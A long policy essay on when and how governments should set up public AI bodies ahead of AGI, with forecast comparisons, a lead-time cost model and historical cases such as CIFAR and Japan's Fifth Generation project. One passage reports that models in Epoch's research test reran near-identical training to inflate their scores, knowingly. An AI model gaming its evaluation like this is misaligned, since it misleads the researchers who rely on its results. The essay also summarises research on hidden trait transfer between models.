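Sarma and colleagues rate the general movement towards earlier dates as a robust signal and any specific date as a weak one, which seems right. They cite an analysis of 95 past predictions about AI in which experts did no better than amateurs, and people tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years away regardless of when they made the prediction. Short-range forecasts have often erred in the other direction, by expecting too little progress. In an exercise that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, AI experts and skilled general forecasters both underestimated how fast models would improve on standard tests.

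Even a forecast that is too fast can be closer than its critics expect. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace their scenario predicted. In July, with more data, they raised this estimate to about 75 per cent. They were assessing their own work, but they had published numbers that anyone could check.

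Officials have not always been so careful. In 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, told a conference on the EU budget that during the last budget negotiations "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". She added that the Commission now expected this "already next year". Her remarks imply that the forecast had moved by more than two decades, but she may partly have been switching forecasters. Dates around 2050 were typical of the models researchers published in 2020, whereas 2026 was close to the date Anthropic was giving governments.

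*What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a sceptical post from Redwood Research, reports that Anthropic told the White House in March 2025 to expect AI that matched Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. That date is now close, and the Riemann proof meets the standard in mathematics, but "most disciplines" is a much broader test. Von der Leyen's forecast that AI would "approach human reasoning" is vaguer still, and nobody could say in December 2026 whether it had come true.

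### The lead-time calculation

A new institution can help with AGI only if AGI arrives after the institution's founding date plus the time it needs to get ready. This condition is enough to compare starting now with starting later.

Suppose an official gives AGI a 25 per cent chance of arriving within 3 years, 25 per cent between years 3 and 8, 25 per cent between years 8 and 20, and 25 per cent later or never. The official spreads the chance evenly within each of the first three spans. These illustrative numbers closely match Metaculus users' forecast in late October 2025, which had a median of June 2033 and put the middle half of the probability between October 2028 and June 2045. The site displayed this forecast beside a related question by Anthony (2020).

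Suppose the body takes three years to become ready and costs £100 million a year. If the government founds it today, it will be ready in year 3, with a 75 per cent chance of being ready before AGI arrives. If the government waits five years, the body will be ready in year 8, and the chance falls to 50 per cent. Starting now costs an extra £500 million and adds 25 percentage points to the chance of being ready in time. This is worthwhile if being ready in time is worth more than £2 billion, because a quarter of that value would then exceed the extra £500 million.

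The government could also keep a small core team for those five years at £20 million a year. The team couldn't do the whole job, but its people, contacts and plans would cut the later lead time to one year. If the government expands it in year 5, the full body will be ready in year 6. There is a 40 per cent chance that AGI will have arrived by then (25 per cent from the first three years and 15 per cent from the next three), so the body has a 60 per cent chance of being ready in time. Compared with waiting, keeping the team raises that chance by 10 percentage points for £100 million, which is worthwhile if being ready in time is worth more than £1 billion.

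The option of starting with a core team also weakens the case for founding the whole body today. Going from the core team to full scale adds 15 points and costs another £400 million, so it is worthwhile only if readiness is worth more than about £2.7 billion. A minister who valued readiness at £2.3 billion and compared only "now" with "in five years" would choose to start at full scale now, even though starting with the core team would be better.

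In general, an early start pays when

value of readiness × chance that AGI arrives in the window > yearly cost × years of delay.

The window runs from when a body founded today would be ready to when one founded later would be, which is year 3 to year 8 in the example. The founding date makes no difference to readiness if AGI arrives before the window, when neither body is ready, or after it, when both are. Cases where AGI never arrives don't affect the comparison either.

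This qualifies the view from the Federation of American Scientists' meeting that uncertainty favours early planning. Uncertainty strengthens the case only when it moves probability into the window, and it can just as easily move probability out. The table uses the same costs and lead times for two other timelines. The hurried one gives AGI a 60 per cent chance of arriving within 3 years, 20 per cent in years 3 to 8, and 10 per cent in years 8 to 20. The slow one gives 5, 10 and 25 per cent for the same periods.

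| Timeline | In time if the government waits | In time with a core team | In time at full scale now | Core team beats waiting if readiness is worth over | Full scale now beats the core team if readiness is worth over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | 50% | 60% | 75% | £1 billion | £2.7 billion |
| Hurried | 20% | 28% | 40% | £1.25 billion | £3.3 billion |
| Slow | 85% | 89% | 95% | £2.5 billion | £6.7 billion |

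Both the slow and the fast timelines weaken the case for starting now. The fast timeline does so because general intelligence would probably arrive within the first three years, when a new institution would still be hiring.

### When AGI may come before the body is ready

A body founded now, in December 2026, with a three-year lead time would be ready about four months before the median arrival date in the current Metaculus estimate, so its chance of being ready in time would be only slightly better than even. If the AI Futures Project's forecast is right, AI systems will outperform human researchers well before such a body has finished recruiting.

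Sarma and colleagues propose a long programme of research on forecasting and measurement, then warn that under the shortest timelines most of it "will not matter", because events would overtake it. They regard this as a reason for urgency. That is only partly convincing, since founding a body sooner does no good if it will still be late. A very short timeline calls for a shorter lead time. The government could achieve this by giving the job to an institution that already has staff and access to models, though it would do the job less well than a purpose-built one.

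An existing institute that could take on the work within a year would have about a 92 per cent chance of being in time under the example timeline, and 80 per cent under the hurried one. A new body with a three-year lead time would have chances of 75 and 40 per cent. How long real institutions take to become useful is an empirical question, but an official who expects short timelines should generally care more about speed than size.

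The meaning of "arrival" also depends on what an institution does. Sarma and colleagues distinguish the moment when a capability first exists, usually inside the company that built it, from its widespread use and from its effects on the economy. A testing body has to be ready when the capability first exists, while a body that studies employment may have much longer. The two could therefore accept the same AGI forecast and still be right to start years apart.

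If the mandate names particular abilities, the official can do the calculation for each, and for some the date has already passed. OpenAI's models had taken over the UK institute's hardest test network by 1 December, so a government with nobody working on AI and network security is already late.

### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation assumes that the body does nothing useful before AGI arrives. This undervalues a testing institute, which can find flaws in current models from its first year. If the full-scale body did £40 million of useful work a year before then, its net cost would fall to £60 million, and the threshold for founding it now instead of waiting would drop from £2 billion to £1.2 billion. The calculation also assumes that a body that is six months late would be worthless, but it would probably still be of some use.

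Other simplifications make an early start look too good. The cost covers only the budget and leaves out any other public research the institution displaces. The calculation also assumes that the institution will be effective once it is ready, although a government might ignore its advice.

The value of readiness is the hardest number to estimate. A 2 per cent chance of preventing £100 billion of damage is worth £2 billion on paper, but almost nobody could say whether the right figure is 2 per cent or 0.2 per cent. Sarma and colleagues set out both sides. Governments that fail to prepare may face dangerous systems without safeguards, while those that prepare too early may still end up with useful staff and testing facilities. But money spent on speculative dangers is unavailable for present ones, and the harm from badly designed precautions is easy to miss because nobody can count the innovations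 they prevent. If the imagined disaster is large enough, multiplying its damage by even a small probability can justify almost any budget. An official should therefore ask advocates how the body would reduce the damage, and by roughly how much.

### What waiting can buy

The only benefit of waiting considered so far is the money saved, but a government that waits may also learn more about when AGI will come and what kind of institution to create.

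A government would be unwise to count on learning the arrival date in advance. Sarma and colleagues expect experts to keep disagreeing until AGI either arrives or clearly fails to. They think very large training runs could show whether current methods are enough to reach AGI, but some of the best evidence, such as how much AI contributes to AI research, is inside the companies. Progress could speed up there before outsiders notice. A government that plans to wait for clear signs needs them to appear at least one lead time before AGI.

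Waiting is more likely to show what the body should do. An institute organised in 2020 around the size of training runs would have missed much of the progress developers have since made by training models to reason and giving them more time to work on each problem. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, concludes that rules tied only to the scale of training are likely to be incomplete. Laboratories and hiring plans designed only around scale are likely to be incomplete too.

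A poor early design can cancel the advantage of starting early. Suppose that a body designed today would be four-fifths as useful when AGI arrived as one designed in five years. Its 75 per cent chance of being in time would then be worth as much as a 60 per cent chance for the better body, and the threshold for founding it now instead of waiting would rise from £2 billion to £5 billion. If today's body were two-thirds as useful, the advantage would disappear. A body that can change its programme as it learns will lose less of the advantage, which is another reason to keep the mandate broad.

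Some tasks also get cheaper with time. IFP, an American think tank, gives the example of formally verifying software, which means proving mathematically that a program does what it should. Doing this for all critical infrastructure today would be extremely expensive, but AI may soon make it affordable. IFP recommends first building ways to measure AI's progress, then using the measurements to decide when to act. But it recommends fixing slow government procurement now, because procurement will delay any new software no matter how good AI becomes.

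The government can start early on work that takes years and will be useful under most designs, such as recruiting a few experts and agreeing terms with developers. It can wait to buy things that it can get quickly or that will probably be cheaper later, including much of the computing equipment. IFP calls the time between the first evidence of a new ability and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". A government can use that time only if someone is already watching for that evidence.

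The worked example understates the core team's option value because it assumes the government expands the team in year 5 whatever happens. In practice, ministers could expand it as soon as the evidence changed, or close it if progress stalled. Suppose the team took two years to become competent and after that always had a year's warning of AGI. It could then be ready for any arrival after year 3, the same 75 per cent chance as the full-scale start, and the government would pay for the full body only when it was needed. This is the best case, since nobody can promise such reliable warnings. But a government with a core team needs only one year of warning, rather than the three it would need if it started from nothing.

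Staging carries the risk that the second stage never comes. Ministers may treat the small team as proof that they have dealt with the problem, or the treasury may refuse to expand it when the evidence arrives. EPSRC's staged grant at least specifies the sum that a successful review would release, but a core team without such a commitment may stay small.

### Choosing without a trusted forecast

The comparisons so far use expected value, which means multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability, adding up the results, subtracting the cost and choosing the plan with the highest total. This method works well when the probabilities are reliable, but here they may not be. Xavier notes that the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, has published scenarios for AI up to 2030 that range from a plateau to faster progress, but declined to put probabilities on them. The OECD found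 too little evidence to rule any of them out.

Xavier proposes designing public institutions that would still work if progress slowed, continued or accelerated. Sarma and colleagues also favour strategies that perform reasonably well across many possible futures. This approach is usually called robust choice. One way to apply it is to compare each plan with the best available plan under each timeline, and avoid any plan that ever falls far behind. The next table shows this comparison for the same three timelines, with readiness worth £3 billion.

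| Timeline | Shortfall from waiting | Shortfall from a core team | Shortfall from full scale now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | £250 million | £50 million | none |
| Hurried | £140 million | none | £40 million |
| Slow | £20 million | none | £220 million |

An official who trusted the example timeline would found the full body now, since that has the highest expected value under that timeline. An official who couldn't choose between the three timelines would do better with the core team, which is never more than £50 million behind the best option. The two methods disagree because the full-scale start is only slightly better than the alternatives under one timeline and is worse by a larger margin under another. They agree if readiness is worth more than £6.7 billion, because the full-scale start is then best under all three timelines, or if it is worth less than £1 billion, because waiting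 is then best under all three.

A more cautious official might ignore probabilities and choose the option whose worst possible mistake, across all arrival dates, is smallest. If AGI came in year 4, only the full-scale body would be ready, and a government that had chosen the core team would have lost £3 billion of value to save £400 million. If AGI came in year 2, or never, the full-scale start would have wasted £500 million. That is the much smaller mistake, so the cautious official would found the whole body now. The official would make the same choice whenever readiness was worth more than about £900 million, however small the chance of AGI arriving in year 4. This reasoning repeats the argument from disaster and is open to the same objection, that it lets an unlikely date decide the whole budget.

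Robust choice is therefore more useful for guarding against a mistaken forecast than against every conceivable date. An official could take three or four timelines that serious forecasters hold, work out the results under each, and be wary of any plan that works only under one of them. With the forecasts of late 2026, this will often favour starting with a core team or a new unit inside an existing institute. The case for going straight to full scale is stronger if the body would do valuable work on current systems anyway, or if a small team couldn't shorten the later lead time much.

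Participants at the Federation of American Scientists' meeting called for "no-regrets" actions, meaning steps worth taking whatever the timeline. The aim is good, but the name is slightly misleading. If AGI arrives in year 2, or not for 30 years, the core team in the example will have cost £100 million without affecting whether the government was ready. Advocates would do better to admit the possible loss and show that it is small compared with the likely benefit.

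## Testing the claim that early systems shape later ones

In the timing calculation, an institution counted as useful only if it was ready when general intelligence arrived. Many advocates of an early start think a public body could matter well before then by influencing the earlier systems that engineers will build general intelligence from.

The argument has three premises: later AI inherits important features from earlier AI, a public body can influence the earlier AI, and that influence lasts through every generation of systems until AGI. If all three are true, a government can gain some say over AGI without knowing when it will come, and the disputes over forecasts matter less. But one premise can hold while another fails. For example, a trait might pass reliably from model to model inside a company that no public body can influence.

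### What later systems inherit

Engineers usually reuse code, training data and methods, and published research can get into a new model without anyone deciding to put it there. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a case from Epoch AI's tests of whether models could rediscover a training technique from a January 2026 paper. Before the researchers had finished their write-up, developers released newer models that had probably been trained on the paper and showed signs of having memorised it. The idea had moved from a research paper into commercial AI within about nine months. A public laboratory that publishes its methods may reach future models the same way, though it can't control how developers use those methods.

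Models also help make their successors by writing code, producing training data and grading answers. Traits can pass from one model to the next this way, and the transfer can be hard to detect. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) made a model favour owls and had it write lists of numbers unrelated to owls. When they trained a second model on the numbers, it favoured owls too. The effect largely disappeared when the two models had different starting points, so traits probably pass this way within one company's family of models rather than across the industry. A public body with no part in that company's training would have little influence over which traits are passed on.

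Tests and standards are easier for outsiders to supply. Epoch AI created an index that combines scores from many AI tests into one number. Anthropic then made its own version, which METR later used to measure the company's progress. Governments have also been involved in this work. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) paid Epoch AI to interview AI researchers about how their own work is being automated and how to measure it, according to AISI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*. Epoch AI has since listed more than sixty tasks in AI research and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. METR works with AISI, belongs to a US government consortium on AI safety and gives the European AI Office technical help.

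Individual tests become less useful as models approach full marks, so choosing what to measure is often the more lasting contribution. That choice can have side effects, because developers tend to improve whatever is scored. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) warns that most tests of automated research cover narrow tasks whose results are easy to verify. A public body that favoured such tests for their convenience might encourage companies to get better at those tasks.

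Researchers who change employers take their habits and judgement with them. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, and researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral, the French AI company. In *Pathways to AGI*, Fletcher and Khan (2026) treat these moves as a pathway in their own right and also look for "leverage nodes", small decisions that had large effects later. Historians can find these by working backwards from the systems that succeeded, but officials have to pick them in advance.

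### Why some early choices last

A public body's influence on AI models can fade even if each generation inherits from the one before. If each generation keeps 80 per cent of what the body contributed to the previous one, about a third is left after five generations and about a tenth after ten. An early choice can reach AGI mostly intact only if something makes it harder to replace over time.

The economic historian Paul David gave the standard example in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). Typewriter makers settled on the QWERTY keyboard in the nineteenth century. Typists learned it, offices bought machines their typists could use, and new typists learned the layout offices had. These choices were sensible, but they kept the layout in place long after the mechanical reasons for it had gone.

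In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist W. Brian Arthur used a simple model to show how early adoption can shape later choices. Two technologies, A and B, compete for adopters who arrive one at a time in random order. Half prefer A and half prefer B, but everyone also gains from choosing what others have chosen. Suppose that people who prefer A value it at 10 and B at 8, that the reverse holds for people who prefer B, and that each previous adopter adds 0.1 to a technology's value. People who prefer A will choose B once B is more than 20 adopters ahead. Chance decides which technology takes the early lead, but after the lead passes 20, every newcomer chooses the leading technology.

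Suppose a government pays for the first ten adopters of A. With these numbers, A's chance of winning rises from 50 per cent to about 74 per cent. If the government waits until B is 200 ahead, paying for ten adopters of A achieves nothing. This difference makes it attractive to act on precursors. But A may not be the better technology. Arthur showed that a market can settle on an option that is worse in the long run, and a subsidy can cause this as easily as luck can.

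Other economists doubt that lasting mistakes of this kind are common. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis found only weak evidence that the rival Dvorak keyboard was better, and argued that when an alternative is much better, somebody usually profits from organising the switch. Developers' choice of model design seems to fit their account fairly well. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind current language models, in 2017, and within a few years developers had dropped the older recurrent networks for most language tasks. Lock-in looks more likely for chips and their programming tools, because each new user makes it more worthwhile to write software for the same hardware.

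In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma for governments. While a technology is new, a government can change it cheaply but doesn't know what effects it will have. By the time the effects are plain, people and firms depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Advocates of early institutions usually cite the second half of this dilemma, but the first half counts against them, because a government that acts early knows least about the technology's effects. Collingridge advised preferring decisions whose mistakes would show up quickly and cost little to correct.

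### AI that helps to build AI

The best current evidence that AI is shaping its successors comes from inside Anthropic. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the work, interviewed about fifteen employees, and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

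Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, but METR said it would not be surprised if the true speed-up was nearer 1.3 or 3. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, and thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause.

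If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers by more than that. Cotra (2026), who is at METR but did not work on the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. A model's abilities depend on both its algorithms and the computing power used to train it. Since training computing power didn't grow faster, algorithms had to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for the overall pace to double. Improving algorithms takes labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power stays fixed, research output grows with the square root of labour, so doubling output takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine.

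Cotra then raises the figure to about ten, because the easy ideas run out sooner when research moves faster. She calls the number very uncertain, though it is close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic staff informally report. Thomas Kwa (2026), also of METR, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. He concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, if the new code is as good and concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

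An experiment by Epoch AI seems to be evidence against the claim that early systems shape later ones. Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of GPU time, with no internet access, and asked them to invent a better method of post-training, the stage that refines a model after it has learned from a large body of text. Both fell far short of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent method developed by humans in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

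On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain. Owen and Bye cut that to 15 per cent after accounting for how much Sol's technique slowed training and excluding gains from repeated runs. They count Fable 5's attempt as no improvement. Both models reran nearly identical training and benefited from random variation, although their transcripts showed they recognised this would inflate the scores. Even the newer models that had probably seen the paper fell short, so coming up with the idea was not the only obstacle.

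The two results are compatible because METR studied a company and Epoch studied models working alone. At Anthropic, people choose the questions, notice bad results and take over when a model gets stuck. If AI did nine-tenths of a researcher's work almost instantly, the researcher could work ten times as fast, but the same AI might fail any test that required the whole job. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though staff described "signs of life". Kirgis and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. Agents did all the engineering on two unpublished questions, but the original researchers rejected both results.

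The studies also covered different models. Epoch tested models that the public can use, while METR saw data on unreleased ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had hardly changed apart from a single jump. Including the unreleased models makes the acceleration much clearer.

METR's findings strongly support the first premise, that earlier AI helps to produce later AI. They provide less evidence about which traits earlier AI passes on, and Epoch's results give some reason to worry about those traits. A company that relies on models to run experiments on their successors may build on inflated results unless people check them, and checking takes up some of the time the models saved.

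METR's report is rather discouraging for the second premise, that a public body can influence the process. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had gained access with the company's consent. A government institute without that consent, or the legal power to demand access, would find it hard to see how one model was shaping the next, let alone change it.

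### Canada's bet on neural networks

The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) is an older example of public support for early AI research. Founded in 1982 and supported by public and private money, it brings together researchers from different universities to work on risky questions. Its first programme, in 1983, covered artificial intelligence, robotics and society. CIFAR lists Geoffrey Hinton among the first group of researchers and quotes him as saying he moved to Canada in 1987 partly because CIFAR offered him a fellowship.

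Hinton worked on neural networks, programs loosely modelled on the brain that learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules. By the early 2000s most AI researchers had lost interest in them. In 2004 he, Yoshua Bengio, David Fleet and others successfully proposed a programme called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception, according to CIFAR (2024). Yann LeCun also joined. The budget was roughly a million Canadian dollars a year, though that figure doesn't come from CIFAR's own accounts. The money mainly kept a scattered group in regular contact while its members kept working at their own universities.

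For eight years the programme had little that a minister could have shown to voters. Then in 2012 Hinton and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a neural network trained on two video-game graphics cards. Google hired Hinton the next year and Facebook hired LeCun. Sutskever later co-founded OpenAI. CIFAR's publication list for the programme includes work on speech recognition from 2013 and a 2015 review of deep learning, the use of many-layered neural networks. Farrow (2019) reports in *Turing Award honours CIFAR's 'pioneers of AI'* that Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Hinton also shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024.

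Much of this story comes from CIFAR itself, which takes credit on its history page for "kickstarting the revolution in artificial intelligence". That is probably too strong. In 2011 a Swiss group under Jürgen Schmidhuber used neural networks on graphics cards to beat people at recognising traffic signs. Deep learning also needed fast graphics cards, which the games industry paid for, and huge collections of labelled images, which the internet made possible. Without CIFAR, other researchers would probably have developed much the same methods somewhat later. Still, the programme spent perhaps a million dollars a year and kept good people working on the right idea when few other funders would support it.

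### Japan's bet on logic programming

Japan's trade and industry ministry made a much larger bet in 1982 with its Fifth Generation project, which set out to build computers for "knowledge information processing", roughly what people now call applied AI. The planners chose logic programming, in which a programmer writes facts and rules and the computer draws conclusions from them, and wanted to run it on machines with many processors working in parallel. Haridi and Sundström's *Some Reflections on the Fifth Generation Project* describes the two main aims as tools for advanced reasoning with symbols and parallel hardware fast enough to run them. The project was also meant to answer the accusation that Japan lived off other countries' research.

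The ministry set up a central institute, ICOT, with staff from its member computer manufacturers. The schedule allowed three years for initial research, four for building the parts and three for a working prototype. Planners wanted between 100 million and a billion logical inferences per second, when an ordinary workstation managed about 100,000. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the cost from 1982 to 1992 at 54.15 billion yen, or $416.54 million, and the staff at around 100 young engineers.

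ICOT met its technical target, with machines that reached 150 million inferences per second. Edward Feigenbaum and his co-authors called KL1, its programming language for parallel machines, excellent. Feigenbaum, an American AI researcher, had co-written a 1983 book warning that the project could leave the United States behind. In his later evaluation, he found that the applications never got past demonstrations. Customers had little they could use, and the project's reliance on Prolog, a logic programming language outside the mainstream, disappointed the manufacturers.

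The computer scientist Ehud Shapiro (1992) reached a similar verdict at a workshop in Tokyo. He thought the project had shown that logic programming was practical, but not that it was clearly better than the alternatives. He blamed this mainly on the fact that ICOT's own teams had written the applications, in what he called an artificial setup. He would have had people who needed the programs write them. Other speakers told the ministry that the hardware mattered less in the long run than the software, and some called the heavy spending on hardware a mistake. The software ran only on ICOT's own machines, so few people outside ICOT could try it.

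Shapiro was not a neutral judge, since he had invented a language that inspired KL1 and joked that a "Logic Programming Mafia" had come to press the ministry for more money. He warned that the software would "simply die" without further support, and suggested moving it to ordinary computers and funding about 50 outside research groups to use it, at 10 million yen a year each. By then ordinary workstations were overtaking the special machines, because standard chips had improved much faster than the planners expected.

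The project did influence other governments. The United States spent $1 billion on its own Strategic Computing Initiative between 1983 and 1993, and Britain and the European Community started programmes too. But these countries were reacting to Japan's ambition, and most didn't adopt its design. ICOT's planners correctly predicted that AI would need parallel hardware, since the chips that train today's models perform thousands of calculations at once, but predicting this some twenty years early did little for Japan's computer industry.

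### What separated the two bets

The Fifth Generation project cost roughly fifty times as much a year as CIFAR's programme, before adjusting for inflation. Its size probably hurt it mainly by raising expectations. The ministry and manufacturers had spent so much that they wanted products within ten years, whereas few people would have noticed if CIFAR's programme had failed. But the Japanese project was not large by the standards of the industry it was meant to overtake. IBM alone spent $1.5 billion on research and development in 1982.

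Breadth doesn't explain much either, because CIFAR's programme was also narrow. Its members were committed to neural networks about as firmly as ICOT was to logic. The institute as a whole was broader, and its first AI programme had supported work on computer vision and on ways to represent knowledge in a machine. CIFAR could add a new line of research without closing an institute.

The clearest difference is that ICOT committed to one design. It tied a language, an operating system and special machines together, so that changing one part meant reworking the others. In Arthur's terms, it locked itself in before many outsiders had adopted its technology. The project did adopt a new kind of logic programming after Shapiro's visit in 1982, but it never seriously left logic programming. CIFAR's researchers owned no special machines, and they bought cheap graphics cards when these turned out to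 suit neural networks.

Luck played a large part too. If standard chips had stopped improving in the late 1980s, the Japanese machines might now seem ahead of their time. If nobody had wanted realistic video games, neural networks might have stayed slow and unfashionable for another decade, and CIFAR's programme would be little known. People also remember CIFAR because the research it funded succeeded. Funders have backed many other small groups with unpopular ideas, and most had little lasting influence.

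Two cases aren't enough to establish how much each factor mattered. Still, a funder can choose how tightly to commit to a design, even though it can't control luck. The Canadian programme cost little enough that its funder could accept failure, and it was flexible enough to benefit from hardware that nobody had planned for. A government that wants to influence precursors would do well to fund several programmes of that sort before it builds one institute around a particular machine. This fits Collingridge's advice, since a small programme that goes wrong is easy to stop.

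### The limits of the argument

Even if later AI inherits from earlier AI, officials still have to judge in advance which systems it will inherit from. A well-informed official looking for the precursor of general intelligence could easily have chosen logic programming in 1982 and would probably have passed over neural networks in 2004. Governments must now choose between backing today's large models, on which companies already spend far more than most governments could, and backing something less popular that may never work. If AGI needs several new ideas, as Negele and colleagues think possible, public money spent on refining current models might have about as little influence on AGI as ICOT's machines had on those models.

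CIFAR's success is also harder to repeat now. In 2004 a few university groups could work at the forefront of their field with ordinary computers, and the institute could reach a good share of them by paying for meetings. Today the leading models come from companies that have enormous computing budgets and keep much of their knowledge private. Outsiders can still contribute ideas, tests and trained people, but the effect of these contributions depends largely on whether a company finds them useful. Companies are slower to adopt methods that restrain their models than methods that make them more capable, so a public laboratory that set out to make AGI safer might mainly speed up its development.

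CIFAR changed how engineers build AI, but this gave Canada no say in what Google or OpenAI did with the results. That kind of influence may be enough for a government that wants better science or a larger share of the world's researchers. But a government that wants AGI to be controllable, or its benefits to be shared, needs a particular property to persist in systems that other people build.

If applicants for funding argue that early systems shape later ones, an official can ask them which property they expect to last and how they would recognise it in a model two generations later. A body that designs tests can answer fairly easily, because it can check whether developers report results on them. EPSRC's hope that its new laboratory will "shape the trajectory of AI model development" is much harder to check, since almost any later success could count as evidence for it.

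## Choosing whether the body builds, tests or funds research

A public AI body with a research mandate can build frontier systems itself, test the systems that companies build, or pay for research that companies neglect. This choice largely determines its budget. The largest proposed public builder would cost more than 100 times as much per year as the UK's AI Security Institute, the main public testing body.

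| | Building frontier systems | Testing other people's systems | Funding neglected research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest useful scale | Billions of euros a year to compete with the leading companies | Tens of millions a year and about 100 technical staff | About a million a year for a network of researchers, tens of millions over several years for a laboratory |
| Dependence on companies | Buys their chips, competes for their staff and can't see their methods | Needs their consent, or a legal power, to examine unreleased models | Low at first, higher once an idea needs a large-scale trial |
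| Risk of speeding up a race | High, especially if rivals see a national project | Low, though developers can use the results to improve their models | Moderate, because anyone can use a published method |
| What remains useful if general intelligence is decades away | Trained people, data sets and scientific tools, but the chips and models date within a few years | Staff, methods and findings about current models, though single tests expire | Nearly everything, if the research was good |

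Most of the money and most of the disagreement concern the first column.

### Europe's "CERN for AI"

CERN is the particle physics laboratory near Geneva where European countries share machines that few of them could afford alone. In 2024 Ursula von der Leyen proposed pooling Europe's AI research in a similar way. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), published by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, is the most detailed plan for doing this. It proposes a laboratory for "trustworthy general-purpose AI". General-purpose systems already exist, so the laboratory could start work without an agreed definition of AGI.

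They put general-purpose AI at the core because general models increasingly match or beat specialised ones at jobs such as finding software bugs, translating and diagnosing illness. Nobody yet has a science for making these models reliable, because their workings are too complicated for people to follow. European hospitals and manufacturers hesitate to use systems they can't trust, so progress on reliability would help the whole economy. The laboratory could still build specialised systems where the benefits looked exceptional. Their example is AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins.

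The step from trust to adoption is the weakest part of this argument. Petropoulos and colleagues cite Deloitte's finding that organisations that trust AI are 26 per cent more likely to adopt it, but people may also come to trust AI because they use it.

The proposed European laboratory would borrow its structure from DARPA, the American defence research agency that paid for the forerunner of the internet. DARPA hires programme directors for limited terms and lets them choose whom to fund. At the European laboratory, a candidate director would spend three months defending a plan before the laboratory's leaders and independent experts. A director who passed would get wide freedom over grants and partners, and the programme would end after five to seven years. The designers would count the laboratory a success even if only a tenth of programmes met their goals. They would reserve at least a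 quarter of its computing and staff budget for basic research, because they expect money to shift towards projects with quick results.

DARPA does little research in-house. That approach doesn't suit training large models or work with military uses, so the plan adds a second track of permanent teams in secure buildings. The laboratory would publish its early models openly. As models became more dangerous, it would license them to approved firms, and eventually run the riskiest ones itself and sell access. Member countries would keep ultimate control. The founders would include EU states and trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada.

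The proposed body would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over its first three years. The EU had capped its computing investment in any single "AI Factory", its existing type of public AI centre, at €400 million, enough to buy about 5,000 of Nvidia's best chips when private companies were building clusters of over 100,000. The body's annual cost would be more than twice DARPA's whole budget of $4.1 billion, so nobody has run an agency of this type at this size. Petropoulos and colleagues concede that two European bodies on the DARPA model, Britain's ARIA and Germany's SPRIND, were too young to judge, and they present their own design, the result of five months' work, as a starting point.

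### The cheaper version, and what Europe has launched

In April 2024, the Commission's own chief scientific advisers had recommended a narrower body, a distributed institute that would give researchers in every field computing power, good data and training in how to use AI. A chemist, for example, would use AI to find new materials. Because AI would mainly be a tool for other sciences, the institute would not have to keep up with OpenAI to be worth its cost.

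The Commission mostly followed them. In November 2025 it launched the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE), a virtual institute with €107 million for its pilot. RAISE has one strand for AI in science and another for research on AI itself, including safe frontier AI, so it kept some of the larger ambition. But the pilot budget was about a three-hundredth of what the Centre for Future Generations had asked for. The Commission left a fuller version to the EU budget that begins in 2028.

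The European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), launched on 2 December 2026, is closer to a builder. It brings together the European Commission, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland, and will combine public computing capacity with private investment in a new research laboratory, according to the French presidency's announcement, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (Élysée, 2026). Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) describes a non-profit project with initial private commitments of €800 million over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the initial funding at over €1 billion and gives an expected opening date in the second quarter of 2027.

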